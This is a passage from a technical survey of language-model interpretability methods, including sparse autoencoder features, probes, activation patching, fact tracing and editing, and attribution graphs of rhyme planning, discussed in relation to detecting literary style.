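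A dictionary's features also depend on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on ordinary web text generally lacked good features for a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. All dictionaries also leave out part of each activation. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues report that these errors are not purely random, so the features may be missing something systematic. The part left out may include information about style.

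### Dictionary features against ordinary probes

Even an imperfect dictionary might help locate a concept. If it had one feature for formality, for example, a probe using only a few features should need less training data and make fewer mistakes on new kinds of text than a probe using the whole activation.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and happy tweets. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features of Gemma 2 9B whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including a linear probe.

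They tested whether a researcher with all these methods available would benefit from also having the dictionary. For each task, they selected the method that did best on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another. With plenty of balanced data, they selected a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The dictionary also didn't help on average when they cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class much rarer. In direct comparisons, it didn't help with wrong labels either.

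The dictionary often did worse than the plain probe when the kind of text changed, which is where it had seemed most likely to help. In one task, a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase, so it represented something closer to an English expression than a concept. Similarly, in the previous section's translated novels, a feature that identifies Flaubert in French might fail in English even if the model's representation of him carries over.

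Kantamneni and colleagues also explain why an earlier study by Bricken and others had favoured dictionaries. In their own tests, probes that used features at the last token beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When they could also combine information from all tokens, using learned weights, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those in a post from a few months earlier.

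Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dictionary features did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The team said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The two studies used different tasks, but they share some authors, including Neel Nanda, so they are not entirely independent. If someone already has labelled examples of a style, an ordinary probe is probably the better detector.

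### Dictionaries of networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries produce much less interesting features when the network has never been trained, as one would expect. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and copies with random weights. They then had a language model label 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels.

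In many cases, the random networks' scores were similar to the trained networks' scores. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that label scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. Scores in this control were close to chance, so the scoring method did not give high scores to everything.

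The random networks did well because they still give every occurrence of the same word the same starting vector. A dictionary can therefore find a feature for "whale", and a language model can label it "the word whale". The label will correctly predict where the feature is active, even though the network has learned nothing about whales.

Heap and colleagues therefore propose measuring how many different tokens activate a feature, using the entropy of its activity across tokens. In trained models, this entropy generally rose in later layers, while features of the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The control with constantly changing vectors also had a wide spread, so a wide spread doesn't prove abstraction. But a feature that is active only on semicolons should probably be called a semicolon feature rather than a style feature, even if its style label scores well.

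### The defence of dictionaries, and their successors

The usual reply is that comparisons with probes test the wrong use of dictionaries. A probe needs labels, so it naturally does well at finding a concept that someone has already labelled. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionaries should be used to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Kantamneni and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a probe finds only one direction, while a dictionary can split the same information into many independent parts, and that even a perfect dictionary might offer only a small advantage in probing.

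The researchers' own attempts at discovery had mixed results. One feature was active on sentences that a well-known grammar test had marked as correct but that looked wrong. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the test's sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature did much better than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels, even though the dictionary had not been trained to look for such errors. But the researchers later noticed that an ordinary probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences.

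They also found a flaw in a dataset, which is a warning for studies of style. One feature could distinguish the dataset's human writing from its ChatGPT writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The dictionary made this flaw easy to spot, and so did running an ordinary probe over a large collection of other text.

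Heap and colleagues also offer a reply to the random-network result. They accept that a random network performs a simple computation that preserves the differences between words, and that a dictionary may describe this computation faithfully. On this view, the problem is with the label scores and not necessarily with the features. That seems right, but we still need a way to tell learned features from trivial ones, which the label scores were supposed to help with.

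Several newer designs address specific weaknesses. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders contain smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require the small ones to rebuild the activations on their own. Training therefore penalizes a general feature more heavily if it fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. Transcoders predict the output of a model's feed-forward part from that part's input, so their features describe a step in the computation. Crosscoders use one shared set of features for several layers, which suits a concept that no single layer contains. Parameter decomposition is a more radical alternative that splits up the network's weights instead of its activations. It responds to Sharkey and colleagues' objection that all dictionaries find directions in activation space, which are what the network's mechanisms work on rather than the mechanisms themselves.

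None of these designs has yet been shown to solve the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka ones. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers still train and analyse dictionaries in 2026, and the better studies treat a feature's label as a hypothesis and test it by removing the feature.

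### A feature for Shakespeare's name

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, has a page for a Gemma feature labelled "references to Shakespeare". It would be easy to take this as the place where the model represents Shakespeare's style, but the tokens it promotes tell a different story:

| Token | Effect on its score |
|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 2.33 |
| Shakspeare (an old spelling) | 1.51 |
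| Macbeth | 0.77 |
| Hamlet | 0.70 |
| Chaucer | 0.69 |

The other five tokens in the top ten are fragments or variants of Shakespeare's name. None is a word like "thou" or "hath", and "Chaucer" is more likely to come next in an essay on English literature than in a soliloquy. The feature is active on about one token in 12,500. It appears to mark mentions of Shakespeare, and a model could use it to write about him in plain modern prose. A second automatic label on the same page, "shakespeare and beethoven", suggests it may also extend to other famous names.

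The promoted tokens don't completely rule out a connection with style, because they show only the feature's direct effect on the next word. The feature might also affect later layers in ways the list doesn't show. A simple test would be to run the model on a modern encyclopedia entry about Shakespeare and on some of his less famous lines with no names in them. The feature should be more active on the lines if it represents his style, and on the entry if it represents his name.

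A dictionary of the same model might well contain features for archaic pronouns, inverted word order and blank verse. Each would capture part of Shakespeare's style, but Marlowe's writing would activate them too. Shakespeare's style might then be a statistical pattern across these shared features, with no feature of its own.

### Social themes in nineteenth-century novels

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a language model from scratch using only 37 novels by ten women, including Austen, the Brontës, Gaskell and Eliot. The novels contained about 7.6 million tokens in total. The eight-layer model learned to produce the period's sentence structures, vocabulary and, they say, its ironic tone, but its text soon lost coherence. They then trained a top-k dictionary on each layer, with k = 50 and between 2,688 and 4,480 features.

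To name the features, they wrote 665 short prompts, such as "The girl" and "His wife", and labelled them for eleven themes: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. They kept features that were strongly active on between five and 150 prompts and were active more often when a theme was present. This left 523 of about 29,600 features. The number kept per layer rose from four in the first layer to 147 in the seventh.

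Each feature's score is its average precision, which is high if the prompts that activate the feature most have the theme. The best feature, for "male", scored 0.74, but the averages by layer were only 0.22–0.27. Ranking the prompts at random would score about the theme's share of the prompts, which is at least 0.09 for eleven balanced themes and higher if many prompts have several labels. So most of the features are weak detectors, and a few are good ones.

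Mahran and Simbeck also looked at features that responded to two themes. Gender, family and marriage formed a cluster that persisted through the layers. Marriage was linked closely to wealth and society but only weakly to love, which they compare with the novels' treatment of marriage as an economic arrangement. But the prompts alone could produce some of these links. "His wife" counts as male, female and marriage, so a feature that responds to this one phrase would appear to connect all three. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that the results depend on their choice of prompts.

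None of the eleven themes is an aspect of style. Even if the dictionary had a good feature for Austen's irony, this procedure would not have found it, because a two-word prompt like "The girl" has hardly any style. The novelists also share much of their style, and in a dictionary trained only on such novels, the constant *c*, rather than a feature, can represent whatever is present in every sentence. A better test for style would be to look for features that are more active on Austen than on Burney, with the same controls for names and subject that a probe needs.

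### Conflict and threat in generated fiction

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that is much better at writing. The researchers work for Pageshift Entertainment, which develops models for fiction. They trained Ministral 3 14B, an open model from Mistral, on about 6,000 public-domain books, with outlines made from the books. They then trained a dictionary with 82,944 features and k = 64.

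The researchers had a language model read 3,600 samples of generated fiction and propose labels for recurring patterns, rather than starting with a fixed list of themes. Another step reduced the labels to 1,632. The researchers then searched for features that were active where a label applied, and renamed those features after looking at the passages. They tested each feature on pairs of possible next words. For example, for a feature about conflict, they compared the scores for "conflict" and "peace" and measured how much the difference shrank when they removed the feature. They call the passages paired with these tests "traces".

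Six features or groups of features survived:

| Feature | Traces | Average support | Traces that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny clues | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
| General explanatory prose | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |

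A support of 0.847 means the feature multiplies the odds of the expected word over its alternative by about 2.3. A support of 0.016 multiplies them by 1.016, which is almost no change. The researchers had already dropped candidates that failed such tests, so the remaining scores are probably somewhat inflated too.

Only the last entry sounds like a style of writing. It is a group of features active in paragraphs that explain how a story's world, conflicts and characters develop. Agreement in 53% of 216 traces could easily occur by chance, and Zierstek and colleagues accept that the group doesn't behave like a single concept. The test may also be unsuitable, since there is no obvious pair of words whose odds should change when prose becomes more explanatory.

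The two strongest features concern danger and conflict, which are part of what a story is about. A writer could describe a siege in Hemingway's manner or in James's, and "conflict" could be more likely than "peace" in both. These tests are encouraging evidence that dictionary features can influence what happens in generated fiction, though single words are a narrow measure. The tests provide little evidence about how the fiction is written.

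### Traits of a whole passage

The literary results may be about content partly because researchers looked for it. Another possible reason is that a sparse autoencoder codes each token's activation separately. If the model has stored a summary of a passage's style at one token, as it can with sentiment at a comma, the dictionary may still have a feature for that style.

Training makes this harder, however. Suppose that a writer's manner accounts for 1% of the squared length of every activation in a chapter. Without a feature for the manner, the reconstruction error at each token grows by only that amount. With one, the feature takes up one of the 64 available places at every token in the chapter. A feature for the current word, by contrast, removes a large error and is needed only where the word occurs. Training will therefore tend to favour features for words over features for manner, at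 least when the manner is faint.

Other traits are not in any single activation. In the study of fiction by Zierstek and colleagues, the model directed roughly half of its attention to earlier outlines and chapters while writing a chapter. It can look up a plan when necessary without copying the whole plan into every token. A dictionary applied to one token at a time would then have features for the parts of the plan in use, but not for the whole plan.

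One remedy is to average each feature's activity over a passage. The average for a dash feature, like the one Marcílio-Jr and Eler found, measures how often the writer uses dashes, and the averages for thousands of features give a much more detailed version of the word counts used in stylometry. Averaging suits this purpose better than taking each feature's highest value, which is what Kantamneni and colleagues did, because the highest value is the same whether a writer uses one dash or forty. But an average, like a Gram matrix, ignores the order in which features occur in the passage.

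A dictionary can also be trained on longer spans of text. In 2024, Charles O'Neill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on vectors that each represented a whole scientific abstract. Their features were mostly scientific topics, which is what such vectors represent best. In 2025, Usha Bhalla and colleagues kept one code per token but added a training term that rewards some features for staying active across neighbouring tokens. These features varied more smoothly across tokens and represented meaning more than grammar.

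Such a stable feature could represent a writer's style, but it could also represent a chapter's subject, which is just as stable. In *Moby Dick*, it could represent whaling as easily as Melville's prose. Some stylistic traits also aren't stable. In the clock scene, the narration enters Owen's thoughts for a single sentence, "One did leave keys on sills", and a dictionary that rewards continuity would tend to miss this brief shift.

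## Activation patching: testing where information is used

A probe or dictionary feature can detect irony in a model's activations even if the model's output doesn't depend on that information. Activation patching tests for this dependence by copying activations from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. For example, when Tigges and colleagues swapped the activations at commas, the model predicted a different mood for a character.

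### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the usual procedure with a question about landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records how likely "Paris" is as the next word.
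3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If "Paris" becomes likely again, the patched activation carries information that helps produce the answer. The usual measure is the share of the lost performance that the patch brings back:

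recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.65 in the patched run. The recovery is (0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%. It is negative if the patch makes "Paris" less likely than in the corrupted run.

Activation patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. Patching between sentences about the Colosseum and the Louvre traces the landmark. Patching between an English sentence about the Colosseum and its Italian translation traces the language, and patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" traces which fact the model has to retrieve. Parts of the network that respond identically to both prompts don't show up,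 even if the answer depends on them. To trace style, one would need two prompts that differ only in style.

### Restoring an activation and removing one

The procedure above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was *necessary*. Ablation also tests necessity, but it replaces the activation with zeros or an average, which removes everything the activation carried, not just what differs between two prompts.

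The two tests can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine an output that depends on two components, A and B:

| | Output needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone in the corrupted run | No effect | Answer returns |
| Corrupt A alone in the clean run | Answer lost | No effect |

A researcher who only restores activations will therefore miss components that work together, and one who only removes them will miss components that can replace each other. An author's style probably involves both kinds. Long sentences and archaic vocabulary might each be enough to make a model continue in a nineteenth-century style, so removing either one would seem to have no effect.

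### What to patch

Researchers can patch the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer, a single neuron, or a dictionary feature. They can also patch only the connection between two components to test whether the first directly affects the second.

The finest option is to patch a direction or subspace and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For a direction *v* of length one, patching from run A into run B gives

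h(B) + (h(A)·v − h(B)·v) v.

The patched activation has the same component along *v* as run A's activation and matches run B's activation in every direction perpendicular to *v*.

Patching the residual stream at every position cannot show where a concept is used. Each layer of a transformer computes its output only from the residual stream that the previous layer passes on. If we restore the clean residual stream at every position after layer 10, layer 11 and all later layers receive the same input as in the clean run, so the model produces the clean output. Recovery is therefore 100%, whichever layer, concept or model we choose.

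Two smaller patches also have guaranteed results. Restoring the changed words before the first layer restores the clean prompt, and restoring the last position after the last layer restores the clean answer. Patching between these extremes can show at which layer the information leaves the changed words and which positions it passes through on its way to the answer.

### Tracing facts

The best-known use of patching is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studied where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts. In their version, called causal tracing, they created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, such as "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then restored activations from the clean run and measured the probability of the right answer, here "Seattle".

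Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, but the model produces its answer there. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries these facts to the end of the prompt.

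They then tried to change a fact at the place they had found. Their editing method, ROME, replaces the matrix *W* that produces a feed-forward layer's output with W + abᵀ, where *a* and *b* are vectors. This adds a multiple of *a* to the layer's output, in proportion to how strongly the input to *W* points along *b*. If *b* is chosen to match "Space Needle" and *a* to promote "Paris", the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning did about as well, at 99.6%. But on a harder set of false facts, Meng and colleagues report that other methods' edits either failed to carry over to new wordings or disturbed related facts, while ROME largely avoided both problems.

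### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where tracing locates it, and found little relationship. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Tracing often pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods normally change. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

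These figures slightly overstate the case. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects poor results in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Even when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

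Hase and colleagues argue that tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact, but that where an intervention can best change the fact is a separate question. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change in one layer may override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact, and successful edits at many layers fit that conjecture. But the same results mean that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies tracing and editing to a different kind of language model, accepts the mismatch between them and gives it as a further reason to test edits directly.

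The best location for changing a concept can therefore differ from the location where the model carries it. For example, if patching found that a model carries Austen's irony at layer 15, another layer might still be a better place to make the model more ironic.

### The choice of corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda again traced facts in GPT-2 XL, using two kinds of corruption. The peak in the middle feed-forward layers was two to five times as high when they added noise to the subject as when they replaced it with a similar subject. They suspect that noise disrupts the network because the model saw nothing like it in training, and they found some evidence for this in a simpler task.

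In that task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, identified earlier by Kevin Wang and colleagues, copy the right name to the output. On clean sentences, they gave 58% of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads shifted that attention to the other name, which was now correct. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. The noise had removed the information but also damaged the mechanism.

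The results also depend on which words change. Replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three heads, but changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every variant of the method. Both choices are valid, since each traces different information.

The choice of metric can also change which location appears most important. The last token of a subject's name mattered 4.3 times as much as the middle ones when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.2 times as much when measured by the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. Probability does not rise evenly with the raw score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a word's raw score may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty. Probability can also hide components that work *against* the right answer. If the corruption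 has already reduced the right answer's probability to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03.

Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it also has a weakness. The wrong answer usually has a high score in a corrupted run, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that score and look like a recovery. Checking the scores of the correct and wrong answers separately can help detect this.

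Some maps also look sharper than they should because researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did for feed-forward layers. Zhang and Nanda found that patching layers together produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers separately. Such a result describes the whole group of layers rather than the middle layer alone.

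### Directions that open a dormant pathway

A concept may occupy only one direction within a layer. Researchers often search for that direction, *v*, with an algorithm that adjusts *v* until patching along it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the search can find a direction that produces the intended change but that the model doesn't use.

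The simplest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that returns its input. From an input *x*, it computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third number contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

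Suppose we now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third number. The patch has used the variation in the disconnected number to activate the dormant one, creating a route to the output that the network never uses by itself.

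Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. They looked for a direction that represents which name comes first, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the patch reversed this preference on average.

| Patch | Direction in a feed-forward layer | Direction in the residual stream |
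|---|---|---|
| Along the whole direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The one in the feed-forward layer loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. Replacing the layer's *whole* activation with the one from the other run doesn't reduce the preference at all. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers.

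The same mechanism may explain why facts can be edited in layers that don't store them. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits are often roughly equivalent to a change along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the edits had almost no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply one of the checks to the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees is the genuine route. Part of that direction is also disconnected, because a change in the third number can cancel a change in the second. With this part removed, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the genuine route. They also note that patching the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed which name the model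 chose in at most 4.2% of cases, and read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a 46.7% shift is large for one component, since three such shifts together would change the choice.

The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself, but it is less convincing against the result for the whole activation. If a feed-forward layer normally passed on the order of the names, replacing everything in it should have had some effect in the right direction. The layer could contain two signals that cancel exactly, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible. Anyone who finds a direction for style by searching for one that changes the output should therefore patch the whole component too. They should preferably search in the residual stream, because no earlier information at that position can bypass it.

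### Parts that compensate for a removed one

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family recalls facts. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer, then how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output for a different prompt.

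For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose the input they relied on. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training and would have encouraged backups to form.

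Heimersheim and Nanda report that the study found the backup makes up for about 70% of the loss. If a layer adds 2 to the score of the right answer, removing it may lower the score by only 0.6. A small effect after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component. This also applies to the ablations in earlier sections. For example, when Khan and colleagues removed an emotion subspace from one layer of the Qwen models, later layers could have rebuilt part of what was missing.

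### Patching for abstract concepts

Most of these experiments concern names and single facts, but recent work also uses patching to study relations and rules. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses prompts that define a relation by example. The clean prompt pairs "Hot" with "Cold" and "Big" with "Small", then asks for the partner of "Clean". The corrupted prompt pairs "House" with "Cold" and "Eagle" with "Small", so the examples no longer suggest opposites. The researchers take each attention head's average activation over many clean prompts, insert it into the corrupted run, and measure how much more likely "Dirty" becomes. Averaging removes most of the information specific to any one word pair.

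A head that passes this test helps produce antonyms, but it may represent the relation differently when the question is in another format. The study therefore also measures whether a head's outputs for the same concept are similar across formats. A head can have either property without the other. Similarly, a head that helps a model continue a sonnet ironically might have no role in an ironic news report.

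*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) separates a rule from the words that illustrate it by copying a head's output between two contexts that follow different rules. For example, one context might always end by repeating its first item and the other by repeating its second. If the head carries the rule, the patched model should apply the other context's rule to the words in its own context. If the head carries only a word, the model should produce that word. This design would suit style well, because a representation of Austen's style should change how a model describes a new subject without introducing Emma or Mr Knightley.

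Patching experiments can also measure the effect on an activation instead of on the model's answer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models combine the pieces of a split word into one concept. It takes an activation from a case where the model succeeds, inserts it into a case where the model fails, and measures how similar a late activation becomes to the model's usual representation of the word. The score is again the share of a gap that the patch closes. One could replace this similarity with the output of a style probe, but the experiment would then show only that one activation affects another, not that either affects the prose.

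### From one answer to a page of prose

Patching works best when two prompts differ in one word, have the same number of tokens and lead to different one-word answers. Every position in one run then has a counterpart in the other, and a single number can measure the result. The two versions of the clock scene meet none of these conditions. They differ in length, so their token positions don't correspond, and they differ in content, so patching between them would trace content such as Owen's father as readily as the narrator's manner. *Weight Patching* (2026) raises similar problems for instruction following, where changing the instruction may change the task, and a single token is often too little to show whether the model is following the instruction. It addresses these problems by giving the same input to two related models and patching between them.

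Patching is harder to interpret in long outputs because each generated word becomes part of the model's input. After a patch has changed one word, later changes may come from that word and not from the patched activation. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches only the model's processing of the prompt, then lets it generate up to 4,096 tokens without interference. Patching every step as well would paste activations from the prompt onto each new token. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) instead patches one step during generation, using an activation from another run of the same prompt, and lets the text continue. It includes controls to check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. A study of style would need such controls too, since a disturbed model may well write differently without matching any particular author's style.

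There is also no right answer to score. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes a form of patching for open-ended output that uses the model's own sampled response in place of a labelled answer. Researchers can also fix two continuations in advance, such as "One did leave keys on sills" and "He always left keys there", and measure how a patch changes the odds between them, calculated by summing the log probabilities of each continuation's tokens. This avoids the problem of timing, but it tests one sentence, and a single unusual word can dominate the total. Scoring whole generated pages with a classifier would cover more of the style, but the score would also reflect anything else the classifier has learned to detect.

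The greatest difficulty is that evidence of a style is spread over a whole passage. If a prompt contains a hundred tokens of Austen, restoring the activation at any one of them may recover almost nothing, because the other 99 still come from the plain version. Restoring the residual stream at all hundred positions is guaranteed to recover everything, so the result is uninformative. Restoring one attention head's output at all positions is a better compromise, because it could fail, so any recovery is evidence that the head matters.

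Rhyme is one of the few literary traits that avoid most of these difficulties, because it depends on a single word at a known place. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), for example, patches between couplets whose first lines differ only in their last word, such as "bliss" and "joy".

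## Causal tests on rhyme and authorship

Rhyme gives experiments a clear criterion for success. If the first line of a couplet ends in "night", a program with a pronouncing dictionary can check whether the second ends in a rhyming word like "light". Researchers want to know when the model chooses that word. It could improvise, writing most of the second line without regard to its ending and finding a rhyme only when it gets there, or it could plan, choosing a candidate before the line begins and writing towards it.

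### How an attribution graph works

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out what led to "rabbit", they built an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output word on one prompt:

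1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
2. They put these features in place of the feed-forward neurons. They kept the attention patterns from the original run as fixed numbers, and added an error term wherever the features failed to reproduce the original activations.
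3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the score of "rabbit".
4. They removed the features and links that mattered little, then grouped similar features by hand.
5. They tested the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the third step simple, because the contributions to a feature's input then add up. If a feature for words ending in "-it" has an activation of 2 and its link to a "rabbit" feature has a weight of 0.6, it adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the "rabbit" feature's input.

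### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. These features then fed into others that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the rhyme.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. A second graph, for the word "like", showed that they promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the best evidence that the model was writing towards a word it had already chosen.

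Lindsey and colleagues also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This doesn't rhyme, so the 70% measures control over the last word rather than over rhyming. The mention of a meadow does make "green" a natural ending, though. One of the successes shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

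The graphs leave much unexplained. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. Nobody can interpret the error terms. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot show why the model attends to the newline when producing a rhyme. The longer chains of influence in a graph may not exist in the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues put most trust in changes to the model's output.

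### Looking for the newline in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. *Where's the Plan?* used patching, replacing the activations at one token, in every layer at once, with those from a couplet whose first line ended in a different word. The table shows the share of second lines that then rhymed with that word.

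| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The results for the last word provide little evidence about planning. Replacing that word's activations in every layer is effectively the same as giving the model the other first line, so this column mostly shows how often each model rhymes. The newline results are more informative because the model can still use the original rhyme word. Only Gemma-3-27B relied mainly on the newline.

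Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the newline rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to carry most of the rhyme information to the newline. Replacing only what they copied there from the rhyme word changed the rhyme 57% of the time. However, the patching used only five pairs of prompts, and success at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between them.

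In the largest Qwen and Llama models, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the newline than from the next token, yet patching the newline had almost no effect. The models apparently got the rhyme from the earlier word, so probes alone would have given the wrong impression.

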